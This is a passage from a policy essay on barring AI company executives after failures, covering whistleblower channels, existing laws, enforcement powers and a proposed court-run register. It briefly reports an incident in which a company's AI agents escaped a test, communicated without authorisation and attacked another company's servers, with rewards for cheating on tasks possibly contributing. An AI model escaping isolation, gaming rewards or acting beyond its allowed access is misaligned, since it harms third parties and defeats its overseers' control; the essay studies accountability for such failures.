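The case against exempting Amodei because of the essay seems stronger if Anthropic is the company that fails. The essay would be good evidence that he understood the danger, but an authority would still have to ask what he did when a specific model worried his staff or outside evaluators. If he delayed the model, he would have a strong claim to exemption. If he overrode their concerns, the essay would make his position worse. If another company caused the disaster, he would not need an exemption, because the bar would apply to that company's leaders.

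The same test can distinguish between warnings from less senior people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed, leads the company's work on testing alignment, or whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for AI far more capable than humans. Hubinger's statement is closer to a usable warning because it identifies something his own company lacks.

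Public warnings can also hurt the executives who make them, because someone who has warned that AI might escape human control can hardly claim to have had no reason to know of the risk. The California lawsuit already uses OpenAI's warnings in this way. According to CBS News, it cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

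If speaking honestly about risks can only harm executives, their lawyers will tell them to say less, and the public will lose useful information. A fair rule would not exempt executives for a public statement alone, and would count the statement against them only if they claimed not to have known about the risks.

### Where staff can put a warning on record

A more specific warning needs a recipient who can act on it and a reliable record of when it was given. The channels open to staff at AI developers vary widely by place.

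| Channel | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Special protection only for staff who handle serious risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No whistleblower protection of its own |
| EU reporting tool | Open since November 2025 | Uncertain value to staff outside Europe |
| Company policies | In use, and partly mandatory in California | The company usually controls the files |
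| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025, apparently not passed | No legal effect |

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This test is a poor fit for early signs, because the team that noticed a few agents on the internet in May might not have thought that more than 50 lives were at stake.

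Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. The company must update the employee every month. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This would be very useful evidence for a post-failure bar, because directors would struggle to deny having received a warning. But a quarter is a long time in AI development, and a report made in late May could have reached OpenAI's directors only after the July attack.

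Under the law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a heavier burden than Turner would have placed on bankers, and it would help someone like Paul Moore, whose employer said his job had become redundant. The law also forbids contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports, so a gagging order like Moore's could not keep them from going to the attorney general.

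An anonymous report is less useful to an executive who later wants an exemption, because the executive must prove who wrote it. Leaving a signed copy with an outsider would solve this. Companies can also report incidents and their own risk assessments confidentially to the state, through the channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those reports could show what the company knew, but not which executive had argued for caution.

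In New York, members of the public will be able to report incidents to an office within the state's financial regulator. Legislators dropped the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees in the state can still rely on its general employment law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

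The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports through its online tool. From 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation. That protection should help an engineer in Paris or Dublin, but may do little for one in San Francisco with an American employer.

In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy. Such policies are useful for routine problems. But unless a copy of the warning existed elsewhere, an executive who relied on one after a disaster would need the company's own records to prove the warning, just as a banker might need the bank's minutes.

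The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties, would protect AI workers nationwide when they report security weaknesses or breaches of the law. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. Casar complained after the July incident that Congress had passed no new guardrails for AI.

### Causes nobody can trace and failures nobody survives

A recorded warning is useful only if somebody can compare it with the cause of the failure. An investigator can use a bank's accounts to work out how it ran out of cash. But an AI model's behaviour comes from training that adjusts an enormous number of weights, and even its developer may be unable to say which decision produced a particular behaviour.

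OpenAI was cautious for this reason in its account of the July incident. It identified patterns that contributed, such as cheating on tasks and persisting with tasks that seemed impossible. But it said only that it believed the unauthorised communication had grown out of training agents to work together, and that rewards for cheating "may have contributed" to what the main model did. If one executive had warned about the rewards and another about the teamwork training, an authority might never learn whose warning was relevant.

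*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers disclose so little about their testing and governance that outsiders struggle to verify safety claims or work out who is liable for harm.

The authority could avoid part of the problem by asking why the safeguards failed instead of why the model misbehaved. People decide how tightly to isolate a test, who watches it and who can stop it, and those decisions leave records. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar principle in nuclear power, where operators stay liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. An executive who had warned about weak isolation would qualify for the exemption even if nobody could explain why the agents had tried to escape. This approach fails if a model does great harm while every safeguard works as intended.

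The other limit is the size of the possible disaster. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power because the harm could exceed any industry's ability to pay for it. If a disaster killed the executive along with everyone else, there would be no future earnings to take away. Hubinger puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and someone who accepts a risk like that to their own life is unlikely to change course for fear of losing a job.

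Prosecutions and public anger would probably end the careers of those responsible for a disaster that killed thousands, even without a bar. The bar would therefore have most effect after smaller failures and near misses, when executives could otherwise expect to keep their jobs or find similar ones. The American thresholds mostly leave out these cases.

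## Enforcing a bar on AI executives without a licensing system

A bank needs its regulator's approval to appoint a new chief executive, so the regulator can enforce a bar by refusing. An AI developer doesn't need anyone's approval to hire the head of a failed rival, so a bar on AI executives would have to be enforced in some other way. We can only infer how far existing laws could provide one.

### What already binds AI developers

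It would be wrong to call these companies unregulated. The table lists their main duties and commitments on AI safety in late 2026.

| Source | What it asks of developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models, and report serious incidents | €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1m per violation |
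| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Share new models with the government before release | None, because it is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety | None, because it is voluntary |

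If a developer breaks the EU or state laws, the company pays the fine, and its executives keep their jobs unless the board decides otherwise. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away liability provisions in California's law and that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It commits the companies to more supervision, but nobody can enforce it, and a leader who ignored it would not be fined. The June order, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also describes as voluntary, has the same weakness.

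Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, complains that executives treat corporate fines as "just another line item". He has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so he has no obvious reason to be hostile to the industry. He points out that executives can be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors, and argues that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable for endangering the public. This is slightly overstated. An executive who knowingly ordered a cyberattack could go to prison under ordinary criminal law, though one who carelessly let a model escape would probably face no personal penalty.

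### Powers that could carry a bar

Several existing laws let authorities restrict a person's career even in industries without licences. The table compares them with a licence for AI developers, which would need new legislation in the United States.

| Power | Who could impose the bar | What it would reach | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British director disqualification | A court | Managing a company, for up to 15 years | Work for a foreign company |
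| American officer bar | A federal court or the securities regulator | Senior posts at companies with publicly traded shares | Work for a private company |
| Consent order | A regulator or state attorney general, if the executive agrees | Whatever the executive signs | Refuse to settle |
| Exclusion from government contracts | A federal agency | Federal work, usually for up to three years | Sell to private customers |
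| China's Personal Information Protection Law, article 66 | Provincial or national authorities | Senior posts at relevant companies | Cause harm that involves no personal data |
| Approval requirement in a developer licence | The licensing authority | Every post the licence names | Move abroad or rename the post |

British ministers can ask a court to disqualify an unfit director in the public interest even if the company is solvent. This could matter for Google DeepMind, which runs its business from London through a British company. If investigators found that one of its directors had hidden evidence that a model could escape its controls, a court could bar the director from managing a company directly or indirectly, so the director could not get round the order just by changing job title. But ministers would have to prove unfitness, and the order would have little effect on someone who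 left for a company in San Francisco.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek a bar against anyone who has defrauded investors. Elizabeth Holmes, who had escaped the automatic laboratory ban, accepted a ten-year bar in 2018 and gave up voting control of her company, Theranos. Theranos was private, but the SEC could act because the company had raised money from investors.

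The SEC could use the same power against an AI executive who told investors that the company isolated its dangerous tests, knowing that it did not, but not against one who took the same risk and described it honestly. The bar also covers only public companies, so it would not have kept Holmes from running another private one. It will matter more to AI executives if more developers go public.

### The Drizly order

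The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has found a way to restrict what an executive does in their next job without controlling who is hired. It did this in a case involving Drizly, an alcohol delivery company in Boston. In 2018 an employee posted login details for Drizly's systems on a software site, and attackers used its servers to generate cryptocurrency. Two years later, a hacker stole information about roughly 2.5 million customers.

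The FTC alleged that Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about the security problems and had failed to hire a senior executive to deal with them. In October 2022 it proposed an order against him as well as the company, which it made final in January 2023. For ten years, Rellas must ensure that any business he joins has a proper information security programme if both of these are true:

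- the business collects information about more than 25,000 people;
- he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security.

The order isn't a bar, because Rellas can take any job. But it applies to him in later jobs, as Turner's rule would have applied to a banker, and the earlier incident counted against him because he had not acted on it. The order also doesn't depend on an application to a regulator, because the duty belongs to Rellas and he breaks the law if he ignores it.

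An AI version could apply to an executive whose agents had escaped from a test. At the next developer he ran, he would have to isolate all dangerous tests, give somebody the power to stop them, and pay for an outside review. This would be a modest penalty for a serious failure, but it might protect the public better than a bar would, because the executive could still use his experience and his next employer's tests would be safer.

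Such an order is hard to obtain against someone who refuses to sign it. The FTC would need to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, and an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A model's attack on another company's servers may not easily fit that definition. An executive could also avoid the order by taking a job with influence but no formal responsibility for testing. FTC commissioner Christine Wilson opposed naming Rellas, partly because she thought the agency should not second-guess how a chief executive divides his attention.

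The FTC can negotiate harsher terms. In 2021 it banned SpyFone, which sold software for secretly monitoring phones, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. The authorities could therefore write a full career bar into a settlement if their case was strong enough to make an executive accept it.

The defendants in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident are OpenAI organisations, so a settlement could force the company to change its tests and would bind its officers while they acted for it. An officer who left for a rival would no longer be bound unless they had signed the settlement personally.

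### Excluding executives from government work

A US federal agency can exclude a contractor from work for the entire federal government. It can also exclude an executive who took part in the contractor's misconduct, or who knew or had reason to know of it. Bidders must disclose whether any of their senior people are excluded, which makes rival firms less willing to hire an excluded executive.

The case of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, shows how powerful exclusion can be. In 2007 three of its executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the company's misleading marketing. Under American food and drug law, prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives knew of the misconduct, only that they had been in a position to prevent it. The health department then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), an appeals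 court held that the department could exclude them but had not justified the length of the exclusion, and ordered it to reconsider.

This came close to barring executives without proof of personal fault. It had force because federal programmes pay for so many medicines that a drug company can hardly employ an executive excluded from them. Tsetis, who ran a hair supplement company under the same body of law, wrote that personal liability had made him look for dangers missing from the safety checklist. Turner hoped for this effect, though the evidence here is one businessman's account of his own conduct.

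The government has less leverage over an AI developer that earns most of its money from private customers. If federal contracts brought in 2% of a developer's revenue, the board might rather lose them than dismiss a successful chief executive. Agencies may also be reluctant to exclude a supplier whose models they need. Worse, an administration could use exclusion to punish executives for their politics, so the bar should require an independent finding about the failure.

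### Article 66 in China

China already has a career ban that applies to executives in almost any industry. Under article 66 of its Personal Information Protection Law, the authorities can fine a company up to 50m yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for a serious breach. They can also fine the people directly responsible between 100,000 and 1m yuan, and temporarily ban them from serving as directors, supervisors, senior managers or data protection officers of relevant companies.

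In July 2022, the country's internet regulator used this law and two others to fine Didi, a ride-hailing company, about 8bn yuan and its two top executives, Cheng Wei and Jean Liu, 1m yuan each. It announced no ban on either executive, so even a strong case under a law that expressly allows career bans may end only in fines.

The article covers the misuse of personal information, so it would apply to an AI company that illegally trained a model on medical records, but not to one whose model helped someone make a weapon. Another legislature could copy the structure into an AI safety law, with a duty on the company and a ban on those responsible for a serious breach, though that bar would be based on fault.

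### Approval through a developer licence

A licence would come closest to the banking model. The law would forbid companies to train or release certain models without a licence, and the licence could require them to get the regulator's consent for appointments to chief executive and other important posts. The regulator could then apply Turner's presumption when a developer tried to appoint someone from a failed rival.

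American legislators have proposed parts of such a system. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without giving the government the required information, with fines of at least $1m a day for violations. In the previous Congress, the Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* would have created that office within the Department of Commerce. Both bills focus on models, so legislators would have to add a test for company executives.

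Nuclear power has a lighter system. American regulators license reactors and the staff who operate the controls, but they don't approve the power company's chief executive. They can still bar a named person from licensed work. In 2005 they barred Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for five years over misleading records about the condition of the reactor, whose lid was deeply corroded. Siemaszko said he had pressed his managers to clean the lid properly, which would have exposed the damage. A jury later convicted him of making false statements.

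His case shows that a regulator can enforce a bar through the company's licence without approving every appointment. But it also shows that a warning is a poor defence for someone who then signs a misleading record, and that an engineer may suffer more than the managers who overruled him.

Licensing faces political resistance. Forkast reported that all G20 members endorsed principles in September 2026 that advise against creating new AI regulators. The principles are not binding, but they make it easier for a government to refuse to create a licensing system.

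### England's plan for water companies

Britain is considering whether to extend the banking model to water, another industry whose failures hurt outsiders. Water companies in England are regional monopolies, so customers cannot leave one that pollutes rivers or is badly run. In *A New Vision for Water* (January 2026), Defra, the government department responsible for water, promised to consider a new regime for senior accountability and to learn from the similar one in financial services.

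The commitment was cautious, and the law firm Clifford Chance's *Reforming the UK water industry* (2026) says only that executives "may be subject to" such a regime. The regime was not in force by mid-November 2026. *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), published by the House of Commons environment committee (EFRA) on 4 November, described a Water Bill as forthcoming, and ministers still referred to a future bill on 12 November.

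A simpler test has started in the meantime. Ofwat's *New rules on water company executives’ integrity and consumer involvement* explains that since 1 April, water companies have had to check the honesty, competence and financial soundness of new directors before offering them the job. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water, receives the results but does not assess the candidates itself. According to The Water Report, companies must also check that candidates have not been disqualified as directors in any country.

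AI developers could adopt a company-run test like Ofwat's without waiting for a licensing system. But a board that wants to hire a famous founder has a strong incentive to pass him, so the test would need a penalty for approving someone who plainly should have failed. Checking whether a candidate has been disqualified in any country is more useful, because it makes one country's bar effective elsewhere with very little effort.

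The water industry also has an automatic penalty for failure. A company that gets the lowest environmental rating or causes one of the most serious kinds of pollution incident cannot pay its executives bonuses. Defra's *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* says that the ban applied to nine companies in the last financial year and blocked more than £6.5m of potential bonuses.

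Some executives received other kinds of pay instead. Eastern Eye's *£800,000 retention payments put water companies' bonus ban under fresh scrutiny* lists possible payments of up to £800,000 at Anglian Water, £1m at Thames Water and £1.5m at Northumbrian Water for executives who stay in their jobs. All three companies were subject to the ban. The payments could total £3.3m, about half of what the ban blocked across the industry in that year, though they may cover different periods and the companies may have had genuine reasons for them. Ofwat is reviewing whether such payments undermine the ban.

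A rule that bans a particular kind of pay encourages companies to call that pay something else. A bar on particular AI jobs would likewise encourage them to rename the jobs.

### Objections from the nature of the industry

Few companies train the most capable models. If there were ten, and 20 people at each had real power over safety, a bar could apply to 200 people, and a small office could keep track of them. But barring all 20 leaders of one company would remove a tenth of the people with that experience. Their replacements might know less about the systems they had to control.

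That is a good reason to judge the 20 separately, and to let those who fail keep working in research. A barred chief scientist could still run experiments or teach, as long as someone else decided whether to train and release the model. The scarce-talent argument is weaker for chief executives, because having run a company that lost control of its models does not clearly qualify someone to run another.

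A bar is harder to enforce against a founder who controls the company's votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could choose the chief executive even if he were barred from the post. If a bar covered only jobs, a founder could keep running the company through a loyal deputy. American banking law restricts how a banned person votes bank shares, and Holmes's settlement took away her voting control. An AI bar could require a founder to hand his votes to an independent trustee while the bar lasted, but let him keep the value of his shares.

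A founder may also never need another post. After a bank fails, the authorities or its new owners usually replace the leaders, so Turner could concentrate on where they went next. But an AI developer can suffer a serious failure and keep its investors, customers and chief executive. In that case, a bar that applied only to new appointments would not affect the people most responsible. Unlike the banking version, a bar on AI executives has to cover the job the person already has, with enough time for a safe handover.

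Barred executives could move abroad. Their home country cannot stop them from running a developer there, but it can refuse to let that developer sell to its citizens. If California and the EU both did this, an executive they had barred would be a serious liability for any company that wanted American or European customers. A sales ban would not restrain a developer that a foreign government financed for its own use. In that case the bar might even send an able person to a less careful employer, which is another reason to leave research jobs open.

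The easiest way to evade the bar would be to change the executive's title. A barred chief executive could become a senior adviser, attend the same meetings and approve the same releases. The rule should therefore exclude barred executives from any role, whatever its title, in which they can approve a large training run, release a model, overrule the safety staff or set their budget. E-mails and meeting records would usually show whether an adviser was in effect giving orders, though a careful one could give them by telephone.

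An official would also have trouble distinguishing influence from control. Suppose a barred researcher tells the chief executive that a model is ready, and the company releases it. The researcher has only given an opinion if the chief executive asked three people and weighed their answers, but has kept a veto if the company never releases anything without the researcher's agreement. A workable rule would have to allow some influence, because banning all of it would stop barred people from doing research.

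### What legislators have proposed for individuals

By mid-November 2026, no American bill or published proposal appeared to include a bar on AI executives whose firms had failed. Several included other personal consequences, the harshest of which was prison.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a document from Sanders' office, says the bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. People who violated either the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

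The prison terms appear narrower than that summary suggests. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that they would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Companies would also need federal authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. The bill was still in committee when the article appeared.

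A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve the company and permanently end its business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention barring its executives from similar posts. If prosecutors couldn't prove recklessness, those executives could apparently join a rival immediately.

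The bill also differs from Turner's rule in what it punishes. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had violated the ban or the pause, whereas Turner's rule would have applied to executives whose lawful risks ended in disaster. Once the pause ended, an executive who followed every federal rule and still released a catastrophic model might escape both punishments. But the authorisation system could help enforce a bar, because a regulator could withhold authorisation.

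Other proposals put most of the burden on companies:

| Proposal | Main consequence | Personal element |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July 2026 | Fines of up to $2m a day, or $20m for ignoring an emergency shutdown order | None described |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced October 2026 | Civil and criminal liability when AI agents hack something | Could reach people who build agents |
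| RAISE Act 2.0, proposed in New York | Fines of up to $1m a day, then $3m for later violations | A senior officer must certify filings |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Duties to test models, report incidents and admit outside evaluators | None described |

A bipartisan House bill would make companies preserve technical records after an incident, including the model's weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). These records could show what the model did, but enforcing a bar would also require board papers and messages.

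The AI Agent Accountability Act comes from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that one large AI company has meanwhile rewritten its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A career bar has an advantage over fines and damages because an executive could not pass it to a customer this way.

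Under New York's proposal, an officer who certifies a filing couldn't later claim that safety was someone else's job, and the signature would create a dated record. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would also require annual outside audits and cover any developer that had spent more than $1bn on its models over three years.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like Britain's abandoned presumption of responsibility, this would shift the burden of producing evidence away from the regulator, but the company would have to produce it, and before any disaster. The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* also contains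 a duty of care for developers.

Tsetis's proposal comes closest to a bar in the conduct it would punish. He would hold leaders responsible if they released systems they knew to be seriously dangerous, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems. He would not punish them for every failure, so his proposal depends on fault, as American banking bans do. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

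### A minimal design

A bar can work without a licence if the law makes it an offence to employ a barred person in a controlling post. The company then has to check a register before it appoints anyone, much as a Singapore institution must check whether a candidate managed a failed firm. Combined with the lessons of the banking rules, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Every large developer gives an authority a list of the people who control training, release, security and the isolation of tests. A senior officer certifies it and updates it after each change.
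2. After a serious incident, an independent panel decides whether the company has failed. Serious harm to outsiders, a serious loss of control, or the concealment of either would count.
3. The authority secures the company's records and notifies everyone who held a listed post in the previous two years, including those who have left.
4. Each person sees the relevant records and has 90 days to prove responsible conduct. Opposing the dangerous decision in time, and trying to reduce the danger, would be one way to prove it. People approved in advance to rescue the company would be exempt.
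5. A court decides each contested case. Until then the person may stay in the post, but an independent official must approve any new release.
6. The court puts those who fail on a public register for up to five years. They must leave any controlling post within a set time and give up the use of controlling votes.
7. No large developer that sells in the jurisdiction may give a registered person control. The court can order the person's removal and fine the company for each day it refuses.

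This leaves plenty to dispute before the panel and the court, but few people would ever come before either. It also avoids having an American agency impose the bar itself, which has become legally risky since *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The court would have to give reasons for its decision, and either side could appeal.

Suppose a barred chief executive joined a rival as an adviser. An employee could report that the adviser was approving releases, and the authority could ask the court to order the company to stop allowing this. The authority would have to prove only that the person was on the register and had control, not that another disaster was likely.

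The fines must be large enough to deter companies from keeping a barred executive. At $1m a day, keeping a barred chief executive for a year would cost $365m. That is only 0.7% of annual revenue for a $50bn-revenue company, and some boards would pay it. The AI Kill Switch Act proposes $20m a day for ignoring a shutdown order, which would total $7.3bn over a year. The court's power to remove the executive would matter more than either fine.

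The panel also has to exist before the incident, with investigators who understand the systems and have no financial tie to the company. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, defines independent verification organisations, which might supply some of the expertise. But an organisation that had checked a developer's safeguards before they failed should not judge that developer's executives, because it might have its own mistake to hide. HBOS created a similar conflict when it used its auditor to investigate Paul Moore's complaint.

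A state could pass such a law first. California is well placed because many of the largest developers are based there, but an executive could move to another state, and the developers would probably challenge any attempt to control who runs a company elsewhere. Congress could also override a state law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic's draft would displace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The panel would depend on those rules for much of its information. A federal law would be much stronger, particularly if the EU and Britain agreed to recognise its register.

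The companies that signed the White House accord could try a voluntary bar by promising not to appoint each other's failed executives. They would need legal protection first, because competitors that agree not to hire particular people may break antitrust law. They would also decide which executives had failed, so a company might protect its own chief executive while helping to exclude a rival's.

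Until a legislature acts, a personal consent order is the most practical substitute in the United States. An attorney general settling a case after an AI disaster could insist that the responsible executives sign as well as the company, and that the terms still bind them at their next employer. The attorney general would need evidence strong enough to make them sign.
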